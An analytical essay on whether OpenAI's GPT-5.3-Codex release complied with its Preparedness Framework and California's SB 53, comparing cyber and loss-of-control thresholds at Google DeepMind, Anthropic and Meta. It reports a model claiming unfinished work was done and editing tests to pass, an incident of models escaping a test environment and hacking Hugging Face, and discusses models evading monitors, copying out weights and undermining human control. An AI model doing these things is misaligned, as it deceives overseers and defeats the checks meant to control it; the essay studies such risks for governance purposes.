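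OpenAI did have some oversight of the model's internal use. Five months earlier, it had begun asynchronous monitoring, which reviews models' work after they have done it. The monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through OpenAI's standard software. Because the review comes afterwards, it cannot prevent harm or stop a model from disabling other safeguards, so OpenAI considered it inadequate for a Safeguards Report. But the company thought the monitoring gave some indication that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to be misaligned.

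OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* describes how staff used early versions of the model to improve the training and support the deployment of later ones. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statements that the Codex team used the model to debug training and diagnose test results, and that the model adjusted the computing clusters as traffic changed during the launch. A misaligned model given such tasks would be unusually well placed to do damage. OpenAI based its defence on the model's autonomy and did not argue, in the system card or in its published reply to critics, that its internal use was too small to count as "large-scale internal deployment".

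Postponing the public release would not have resolved the disagreement, because OpenAI's staff were already using the model and the disputed safeguards concern that use. If the safeguards were required, OpenAI needed them before the release on 5 February.

OpenAI wrote at the end of the section on misalignment that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it would make its meaning more explicit in later versions.

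### The complaint and OpenAI's reply

Nolan reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore California's SB 53. The group argued that the model's High cyber rating required misalignment safeguards that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law mainly requires companies to choose a safety plan and be honest about following it.

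This part of the complaint depends on the capability-only reading of the framework, but the group's two other arguments do not. The group contended that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

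OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had completed the company's full testing and governance process and "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations". Internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The appeal to expert judgement deserves some weight. OpenAI's framework never made test scores decisive, and its experts had months of experience with the model inside the company. If engineers regularly saw it lose track of what it was doing on long tasks, that might be better evidence than any benchmark. But OpenAI did not publish what its experts had observed, how long a task they had in mind, or what would have changed their minds. The experts also worked for the company whose release depended on their answer. Outsiders had to trust their judgement on the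 question where OpenAI's own tests were weakest.

The spokesperson also used somewhat stronger wording than the system card, presenting the missing evidence as a finding about the model, supported by evaluations and confirmed by experts. "Did not demonstrate" is literally accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had tested the model properly and found it incapable.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, objected to both the interpretation and its timing. He wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". OpenAI can fairly answer that the ambiguity was real, since Zach Stein-Perlman had pointed it out in April 2025, but the company then had ten months to resolve it. OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document as the release that relied on it, so outsiders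 could not tell whether the interpretation had guided the decision or come afterwards.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3-Codex, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, criticized the improvised way Anthropic had decided that its model was safe to release. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin agreed with Brown but asked why the criticism did not apply "with at least equal force" to OpenAI's decision about autonomy.

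Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for presuming High cyber capability. He had long argued that a company should treat a model as High unless it knows the model is below that level. He applied the same rule to autonomy, arguing that even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, the company was required to have the misalignment safeguards because it could not rule out autonomy and its proxies for autonomy were clearly inadequate. He added that OpenAI's advertising emphasized how autonomously the model could work.

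He overstates one point when he writes that OpenAI admitted it could not rule out "High capability in autonomy". OpenAI admitted only that it had no robust test, and the framework has no High level for autonomy. His main argument still holds, because a company without a robust test cannot rule the ability out. His point about advertising is weaker, because companies exaggerate and long coding jobs differ from attacks on defended networks.

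Users' experience was mixed. Mowshowitz quotes Christopher Ehrlich, a programmer who had the model translate the 1989 game SimCity into another programming language over several days with "very little steering". Ehrlich also warned that the model would claim to have finished when it had not, and would change tests so that they passed. He therefore compared the new program with the original automatically and kept sending the model back to work until the two matched. Much of the apparent autonomy came from this arrangement, and the task suited it because the original game provided a perfect check on every step, whereas an intruder in an unfamiliar network has no comparable check.

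Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, investigated the matter separately and, according to Mowshowitz, found OpenAI's explanations unconvincing. Mowshowitz agrees but does not give Adler's reasoning.

Mowshowitz also saw a problem with punishing OpenAI, which had made better commitments than it needed to and had been open about not meeting them. A company that promised less, or wrote a vaguer system card, would have been harder to criticize. This is a reason to be careful about penalties, but it does not affect whether the safeguards were required.

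### Two standards of proof

In a single system card, OpenAI reached three different kinds of conclusion about what the model could do.

| Ability | Evidence OpenAI cited | Conclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Three benchmarks with warning thresholds, all passed | Could not rule out High | Misuse safeguards applied |
| AI self-improvement | Two benchmarks of research and engineering work | Could rule out High | No High safeguards for this category |
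| Long-range autonomy | Proxy evaluations without a threshold, plus expert judgement | No evidence yet | Misalignment safeguards judged not to be required |

The self-improvement row is an example of a well-supported negative finding. The High threshold in that category is the ability of a capable mid-career research engineer. OpenAI asked the model to reproduce real changes to its internal code, graded by hidden tests, and to diagnose 20 research problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex on the first task and slightly worse on the second. OpenAI concluded that it could rule out High capability in self-improvement, but it did not claim to have ruled out autonomy.

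OpenAI could have applied the same standard to hacking and autonomy in two ways. If it had required demonstrated ability for both, GPT-5.3-Codex would not have counted as High in cyber, because OpenAI had no definitive evidence of that either, and the framework would not have required even the misuse safeguards. OpenAI evidently thought that too lax. If it had instead presumed any ability it could not rule out, it would have had to presume autonomy as well, and either reading of the framework would have required the misalignment safeguards.

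OpenAI has a reasonable defence. A company can never rule an ability out completely, so if it had to presume every ability it couldn't exclude, it would have to apply every safeguard to every model. The warning thresholds prevent this for hacking, because OpenAI presumes High only after a model has passed demanding tests. GPT-5.3-Codex had passed those tests but had passed no equivalent test for autonomy. On this view, OpenAI followed the same principle in both cases, presuming an ability once there is a specific reason to suspect it.

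OpenAI had not created a test that could give it reason to presume its models were capable of long-range autonomy. It had named this ability as an area for study in April 2025 but still had no threshold for it in February 2026. A company that waits for evidence of an ability before presuming it, but hasn't decided what would count as evidence, can keep finding none however capable its models become. The company also benefits from delaying the test, because this postpones expensive safeguards.

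There were also specific reasons to suspect autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It had recovered from repeated failures on the cyber range, worked productively for tens of hours when CAISI used it, and improved by 13 points on OpenAI's own proxy. This evidence does not prove long-range autonomy, but OpenAI also did not claim to have proof that the model had High cyber capability.

A better reason for treating the two abilities differently would be stronger evidence against autonomy than against hacking ability. OpenAI's best support for this is the model's zero on CyScenarioBench, which comes closer than the other benchmarks to a real multi-stage attack. If the company's experts relied on that result, they had a serious argument. But the same result also counts against the model's ability to automate an attack from end to end, which is one of the two routes to High cyber capability. OpenAI had this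 result when it rated the model's hacking, and still concluded that it could not rule out High on either route.

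## How SB 53 and other laws treat cyberattacks without human oversight

California's SB 53 made OpenAI's wording a legal matter. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 was the first US law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

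Most of the duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Neither condition concerns hacking or autonomy. A company that meets both must have a framework, and the framework determines which abilities call for safeguards.

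| Duty of a large developer | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Review the framework | At least once a year |
| Publish any materially modified framework, with a justification | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments and their results | Before or at the deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
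| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of assessments of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's capability thresholds, its mitigations, and its review of those mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively internally. The company must also explain how it manages the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight, the danger that OpenAI's disputed safeguards address. But the law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards should follow.

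A company that breaks its own framework, misses a required publication or report, or makes a prohibited misleading statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. For the smallest company the law covers, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a missing safeguard counts as one violation or as a new one each day.

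### Whether a clarification changes the framework

To win a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general would have to show that the model's training, including any fine-tuning, exceeded the computing threshold, and that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's legally binding framework in February 2026. The Midas Project assumed that it was binding. OpenAI has since designated a different document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. If OpenAI denied that the older framework was binding in February, it would need to point to another one it had already published, because the law had required one since January.

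OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that misalignment safeguards were required only when High cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy. The framework's original text fits better with the reading that High cyber capability alone was enough than with the reading that both conditions were always required. If capability alone was enough, the note removed a duty for models without long-range autonomy, which would be a material modification by any ordinary standard. The note therefore looks more like a change than a clarification, though no court has ruled on it.

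A system card alone would not be enough to change OpenAI's framework. SB 53 lets a company use a system card as its transparency report, but a company that modifies its framework must publish the modified framework and a justification. If OpenAI changed its rule on 5 February, it had until 7 March to publish both. A change made that day would not excuse any earlier breach, and OpenAI's staff had been using the model before its release.

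The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This could protect OpenAI's public claim that it had complied, especially since Zach Stein-Perlman had found the wording unclear in 2025. But the exemption covers only statements, so a company that omits a required safeguard because it sincerely misread its framework has still failed to comply with the framework.

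OpenAI could have avoided most of this by amending the framework before it used the model. SB 53 does not require state approval or a waiting period for a weaker rule to take effect.

### What counts as a catastrophic cyberattack

The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

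- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engaging in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The phrase about oversight applies to cyberattacks as well as the other crimes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the same interpretation. If criminals used a model to break into a payment network, directed it at every step and caused $2 billion in damage, the attack would fall outside the cyberattack clause, however much the model contributed. If they instead gave the model a target and left it alone for a week, the attack would probably qualify. The law does not define "meaningful", so a court would have to decide cases in between,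 such as one where a person approves a few important steps. Expert help with a nerve agent, by contrast, would count even if a person supervised the model throughout.

California therefore does connect cyber harm to autonomy, but it does so to describe the harm that companies must guard against, while OpenAI does so to decide when its safeguards are required. Under California's approach, a developer may need safeguards against unsupervised cyberattacks before anyone has shown that its model can carry one out. SB 53 calls for thresholds that identify capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, and such a risk only has to be foreseeable and material. A company without a robust test for autonomy would struggle to show that its best hacking model poses no such risk.

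Human oversight is also different from autonomy, because it depends on what people do rather than on the model's abilities. A script that restarts a stalled model every hour could let it attack without supervision even if it has little autonomy, and a person may watch every command that a highly autonomous model runs.

The clause on evading control gives even less support to a trigger that requires both cyber capability and autonomy. It comes closest to the harm that misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent, and it requires neither a cyberattack nor a lack of supervision. Using the cyberattack clause as a trigger would mainly affect misuse safeguards, because the clause doesn't cover attacks that criminals direct themselves. OpenAI applied its misuse safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex without asking whether the model was autonomous.

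SB 53 also sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An unsupervised attack that caused $2 billion in damage would count as catastrophic under the California law but would fall well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe harm.

Most unsupervised attacks would still not count as critical safety incidents, which companies must report. An incident generally has to cause death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover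 the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

### SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the European code

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a working group, whose recommendations on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers became the basis of SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis of one draft, SB 1047 would have required developers to have governance programs in place before training any model that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. This requirement would have applied regardless of later test results on hacking or autonomy. The drawback is that it would also have applied to expensive models that turned out to be harmless.

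The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act used a narrower standard for harm than SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This would matter for a skilled hacking model whose autonomy nobody has measured, because a catastrophe could be foreseeable without being probable. New York has since amended the act, so this wording may no longer apply.

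The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI separates cyber offence from loss of control, at least as OpenAI applies it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both the code and SB 53, lists them as different categories of risk, each with three tiers. The cyber offence category includes making attacks easier for malicious people and has no condition about human oversight, so it is wider than California's cyberattack clause. Tier 2 for cyber offence repeats the High threshold of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word.

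Separate categories for cyber and loss-of-control risks avoid the older framework's ambiguity, but they can also obscure dangers that involve both. OpenAI's cyber tiers do not cover a model that hacks past the company's own controls. The loss-of-control tiers do, but a model reaches Tier 2 only if it matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. A highly skilled hacking model that stalls after an hour would not qualify. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and does not attach particular safeguards to them, so they are not triggers in the older framework's sense. Still, a company that relied on them to decide when to add safeguards would be waiting for both autonomy and stealth.

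The European rules have an advantage when a company relies on a model's lack of autonomy, because that claim can quickly become outdated. OpenAI says it will update its risk report for a model covered by the EU AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, for instance because of further training or new integrations. It also says it will consider every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating.

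### What California's attorney general has done

By the start of December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta had not announced any action under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. When the Midas Project complained in February, his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that he rejected the complaint.

California Attorney General Bonta acted publicly only after the Hugging Face attack. He announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

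On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging that its testing of dangerous models without adequate safeguards was a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also called OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, an accusation similar to one under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. But neither the CBS News article nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53 or a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

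The older laws suit this case better in some respects. SB 53 provides only civil penalties for violating a framework, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. SB 53 does not prevent this, because its duties add to those in other laws. Other states have taken a similar approach, with a coalition of attorneys general telling OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

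### The incentive to promise less

SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking rules they write themselves. If a company promises misalignment safeguards for every model with High cyber capability, a violation is clear, but if it promises only to do whatever is "appropriate", a violation is hard to prove. Zvi Mowshowitz had a similar worry about punishing OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's newer framework is what one would expect given this incentive. The Preparedness Framework requires misalignment safeguards when OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability internally on a large scale. In the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and covers internal use only "in some cases". The Midas Project could hardly have brought the same complaint under the newer framework, which has no equivalent requirement.

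This doesn't prove that SB 53 caused the looser wording, since OpenAI was also writing for European rules. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) also said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. That older framework still matters legally. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI would risk violating the law if it claimed to follow the framework while ignoring it. But breaking the framework may no longer violate SB 53 in itself, now that OpenAI has named another document as the binding one.

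Still, SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover all ten topics, and the company has to justify any material weakening of it in public. The law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. This could matter in a dispute about autonomy, where the decisive evidence may be what a company's own experts have seen. A $1 million fine gives a company little reason either to rewrite its framework or to build expensive safeguards. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

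An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The legislature dropped this requirement. Audits would have made it harder for a company to interpret its own rules generously after the fact. But the auditors would only have checked whether the company followed its own protocols, so a vague protocol would still have been easy to satisfy. Preventing that would require a minimum standard set by someone other than the company.

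The problem could soon extend beyond California. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress write SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois bill SB 315 into federal law, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains.

Bonta's claim that OpenAI made deceptive promises would be harder to bring against a company that promised less. His public nuisance claim doesn't have this problem because it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, regardless of what it promised. However, California brought both claims only after an attack, while safeguard thresholds are supposed to make a company act before one.

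## How Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta set their cyber thresholds

SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta have chosen quite differently from OpenAI. Some developers distinguish deliberate misuse from unintended hazards that arise from a model's hacking ability, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. OpenAI combined the two when it put safeguards against a misaligned model into its rule for High cyber capability, which led to the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The other three companies deal with misaligned models mostly outside their cyber rules.

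### Google DeepMind's two cyber thresholds become one

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In May 2024, the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* had two for cyberattacks, one for models that attack by themselves and one for models that help a human attacker. Version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) reworded both. In September 2025, version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) kept only the second, and the current version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026) uses the same wording.

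| Version | Automated attacks | Help for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | The model can fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with limited security | The model can enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure |
| 2.0, February 2025 | The model can drastically reduce the cost of end-to-end attacks on organizations with limited security, for example through full automation | The model can significantly assist with high-impact attacks, making them at least ten times cheaper overall |
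| 3.0 and 3.1, September 2025 and April 2026 | No threshold | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale |

In the first two versions, a model that reached either threshold was due for extra protections. Google DeepMind set a lower skill threshold for models with more autonomy, because even simple attacks become dangerous when a machine can launch them cheaply and in great numbers. A model without autonomy had to be useful in much more serious attacks. A conjunctive trigger would require these protections only for a model that had both autonomy and the ability to help with those more serious attacks.

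However, the 2024 threshold for helping attackers concerned amateurs, who may not know what to do when a model stalls halfway through an intrusion. A model that was valuable only to experienced criminals could have fallen below the threshold. Google DeepMind closed this gap in version 2.0 by considering fairly well-resourced attackers, but the new requirement of a tenfold saving could also exclude models that lack autonomy.

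Suppose, with invented figures, that a major attack costs $1 million: $600,000 to find and exploit the flaws and $400,000 to run the operation afterwards. A model that does the first part for free but doesn't help with the second cuts the total to $400,000, making the attack 2.5 times cheaper. To make it ten times cheaper, the model would have to eliminate 90% of the original cost. If human operators account for much of that cost, a threshold that doesn't mention autonomy can still require a good deal of it.

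Version 3.0 has no such figure. Google DeepMind instead compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI, and asks whether the model's help would add harm on a severe scale. For its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, staff still worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several examples of high-impact attacks, and considered how far AI might reduce it. In an analysis like this, autonomy matters because it saves labour, but a model could also save enough labour without it.

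Google DeepMind did not explain why it dropped the threshold for automated attacks. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which announced version 3.0, comes closest to giving a reason. It says the company "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. The company probably no longer considered attacks on poorly defended organizations severe enough to warrant a threshold. It had noted in 2024 that people with limited expertise could carry out such attacks.

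The change loosened the framework for models that are autonomous but only moderately skilled. A model that could break into thousands of small businesses by itself would easily have reached the old threshold, but now someone has to argue that the break-ins amount to high-impact attacks. The change did not loosen the rule for highly skilled models that need human direction.

### Which safeguards the cyber threshold brings

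Google DeepMind now has a cyber threshold that depends only on a model's capabilities, but the safeguards it triggers are mainly against misuse. Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, the company must develop and test these safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that they reduce the risk to an acceptable level. None of this is required for internal use. The company believes background checks and access restrictions already deal with the danger of employees misusing a model.

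The threshold also has a recommended security level for the model's weights, which version 3.1 raised to "Security Level 2+". The additional measures may include dedicated insider-risk teams, sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs, and 24-hour incident response. Google DeepMind notes elsewhere in the framework that protecting weights from theft also helps to stop a model from copying out its own weights. This security level would therefore offer some protection if a highly skilled hacking model were misaligned, whether or not the model was autonomous, although the company chose it to guard against human thieves.

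Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each Critical Capability Level, and a model that reaches it gets a closer assessment and a response plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on a site that tracks companies' documents. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, it gave trusted cyberdefenders access first because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

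Google DeepMind may also accept more risk when releasing a model if another company has already released an equally capable one with weaker protections, because its own release would then add little danger. This reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every company follows it, the most careless one sets the standard for all of them.

### A separate threshold for stealth

In 2024, Google DeepMind also had a general threshold for autonomy. A model met this threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain copies of itself on rented hardware. The company classed this as a misuse risk and left risks from misaligned AI to future versions of its framework.

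In version 2.0, Google DeepMind dropped that threshold and added two for "deceptive alignment", the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Both concern instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. At Level 1, a model can find and use relevant details of its own deployment (situational awareness) and get around basic oversight (stealth) well enough that, without further protections, the company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The remedy was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At Level 2, the model can evade that monitor too, and Google DeepMind had no remedy yet.

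In version 3.0, Google DeepMind described these thresholds as "illustrative only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 turned Level 1 into a "Tracked Capability Level", a new class for significant but not severe harm, and dropped Level 2. If a model reaches the tracked level, the company must periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including from high-risk internal uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

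A model can meet this threshold without expert hacking skill or long-range autonomy. That seems sensible, since some harmful acts, such as switching off a monitor, take only a few steps. Hacking skill still matters because it is one way to get around oversight.

The definition also does not require the company to show that a model would undermine human control, only that it cannot rule this out given the model's awareness and stealth. But the company still has to judge how much awareness and stealth is enough, and a company could use that judgement to avoid the threshold, much as OpenAI could with autonomy.

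Google DeepMind can also accept the risk if a model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed to cause harm. A capable model with no inclination to cause harm is much less worrying, but a model's propensities are hard to establish because it may behave better when it recognizes a test.

The framework has two other weaknesses here. The stricter levels for misalignment depend on AI research ability, such as automating the work of any Google team that improves AI. A model that is excellent at hacking but mediocre at research would reach only the tracked level, although it might do severe damage inside the company. Google DeepMind also ties its full capability assessment to a new model's first external deployment, and staff may start using the model before then. The company says it manages risk at various points in development, which could catch the problem earlier.

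Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats cybersecurity as a misuse risk and covers loss of control in a separate chapter. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google, in its summary of the assessment, could not rule out various thresholds.

### Anthropic's policy has no formal cyber threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold specifically for hacking when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The first version, released in September 2023, came closest to having one. It required stronger protections for a model that either substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomy, such as being able to copy itself. Catastrophic misuse could have included cyberattacks, but Anthropic did not define how good at hacking a model would have to be to require those protections.

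In version 2.0, Anthropic (2024) set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research. A model would reach the research threshold if it could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company or dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic also planned to investigate cyber operations, but did not decide which results would require which safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI took roughly the opposite approach, setting thresholds for hacking and making long-range autonomy a research category. OpenAI worries about hacking combined with autonomy, but each company had a firm rule for only one of these and was still studying the other.

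Under these early versions, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In its place, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) offers recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of the company's own plans, and Risk Reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. The policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. But it now relies more on explaining risks in public than on safeguards that a threshold automatically requires.

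Anthropic also addresses autonomy inside a company in its Risk Reports. In the report on Mythos Preview, it considers the risk that a model with powerful access to an organization's systems might autonomously exploit or tamper with them, or manipulate the organization's decisions, in a way that makes serious harm more likely later. For example, the model might alter the results of AI safety research. Anthropic examines the model's current use, abilities and propensities together.

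This approach avoids much of the argument over triggers. Anthropic doesn't need to prove long-range autonomy before analysing what a misaligned model could do, and a model's lack of autonomy can count in its favour within the analysis. OpenAI's framework would work in much the same way on the capability-only reading. The disadvantage is that a report doesn't itself add any safeguards, so Anthropic could describe a danger candidly and still decide that its existing protections are good enough.

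Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but the company also tests models under its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53 and which covers cyberattacks.

### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its best hacking model, although no threshold required it to. It wrote in the model's system card that it had decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". Instead, it gave selected partners access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have risked letting anyone with a credit card obtain zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) for every major operating system and browser.

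These reasons to fear misuse apply whether or not the model can work alone. Anthropic treated hacking ability as a sufficient reason to limit access to Mythos Preview. But the model also did well on simulated multi-step attacks, so its case does not show whether Anthropic would have been equally strict with a model that kept stalling.

Anthropic said that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers of a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think*, disagreed about what this meant. One interpretation was that the policy had failed to control the release of a dangerous model. A commenter found this too pessimistic and suggested that Anthropic was only distinguishing a specific threat from the danger of an AI system that is too powerful in general.

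The commenter's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection. Anthropic's policy was meant for catastrophic risks, yet it did not require any restriction on a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic chose to be cautious, but the policy would have let it be careless. That freedom matters more when a company is short of money or a competitor has just released something similar. Discretion does allow a faster response, because Anthropic could act on the model's ability at once, without first agreeing on a definition of High capability or a test for autonomy.

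Anthropic continued to base access on dangerous skills. In June 2026, it released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners.

### Meta's thresholds describe the attack

Meta begins with the disaster it wants to prevent. In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta (2025) listed catastrophic outcomes, described scenarios that could lead to them, and asked how much a model would contribute. It had three outcomes for cybersecurity:

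- the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate network protected according to best practice, for instance with fully patched software and multi-factor authentication;
- the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-day flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and fix them;
- widespread economic damage from long-running fraud and scams on a large scale.

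Autonomy is part of the first outcome. An attack on a well-protected company takes many steps, including getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving between machines. If a person has to plan these steps, the attack is not automated from end to end. Meta doesn't need a separate test for long-range autonomy, because a model that can carry out the whole attack alone has already shown a good deal of that autonomy. The second outcome also requires automation, but the task is narrower and a model might complete it in a short session.

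Meta's risk levels soften this requirement. A model is Critical if it would uniquely enable one of the scenarios, and High if it would help significantly with one without being enough to carry it out. Meta would stop developing a Critical model until it had reduced the risk, and would not release a High one. So a model that cannot complete the network attack by itself can still be High if it makes the attack much easier for people.

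The word "uniquely" in Meta's definition of Critical creates a different problem. If criminals can already carry out a scenario with another company's model, Meta could argue that its own model enables nothing new, which could keep a dangerous model below Critical. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the threshold even if others already have. Google DeepMind considers competitors' models only when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

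A threshold defined by an outcome is easy to understand, and it keeps attention on real damage instead of benchmark scores. But nobody can test for the outcome directly, and deciding whether a model would "enable" an attack on a real corporation takes as much judgement as deciding whether it has long-range autonomy. A company that waits for the complete outcome may also learn too late that its model can produce it, so the High level is essential to Meta's design.

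Version 1.1 of Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Version 2, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control as a third area. Meta now addresses the danger of a misaligned model separately from its cyber rules, as Google DeepMind and Anthropic do.

### What each design would require of a skilled model that stalls

The hypothetical model from the first section is as good as the best human specialists at finding software flaws, but it stalls after working alone for about an hour. Suppose its developer cannot tell whether better software would let it work for much longer.

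Google DeepMind would probably have to treat this model as having reached its current cyber threshold, since capable criminals could use it in high-impact attacks. The model would then need misuse safeguards and a safety case before release, and stronger security for its weights. The stall would matter only if it greatly reduced the expected harm. For internal use, the company would ask whether the model could understand its situation and evade oversight. A model with expert hacking skills could well do both, and its unproven autonomy would not exempt it.

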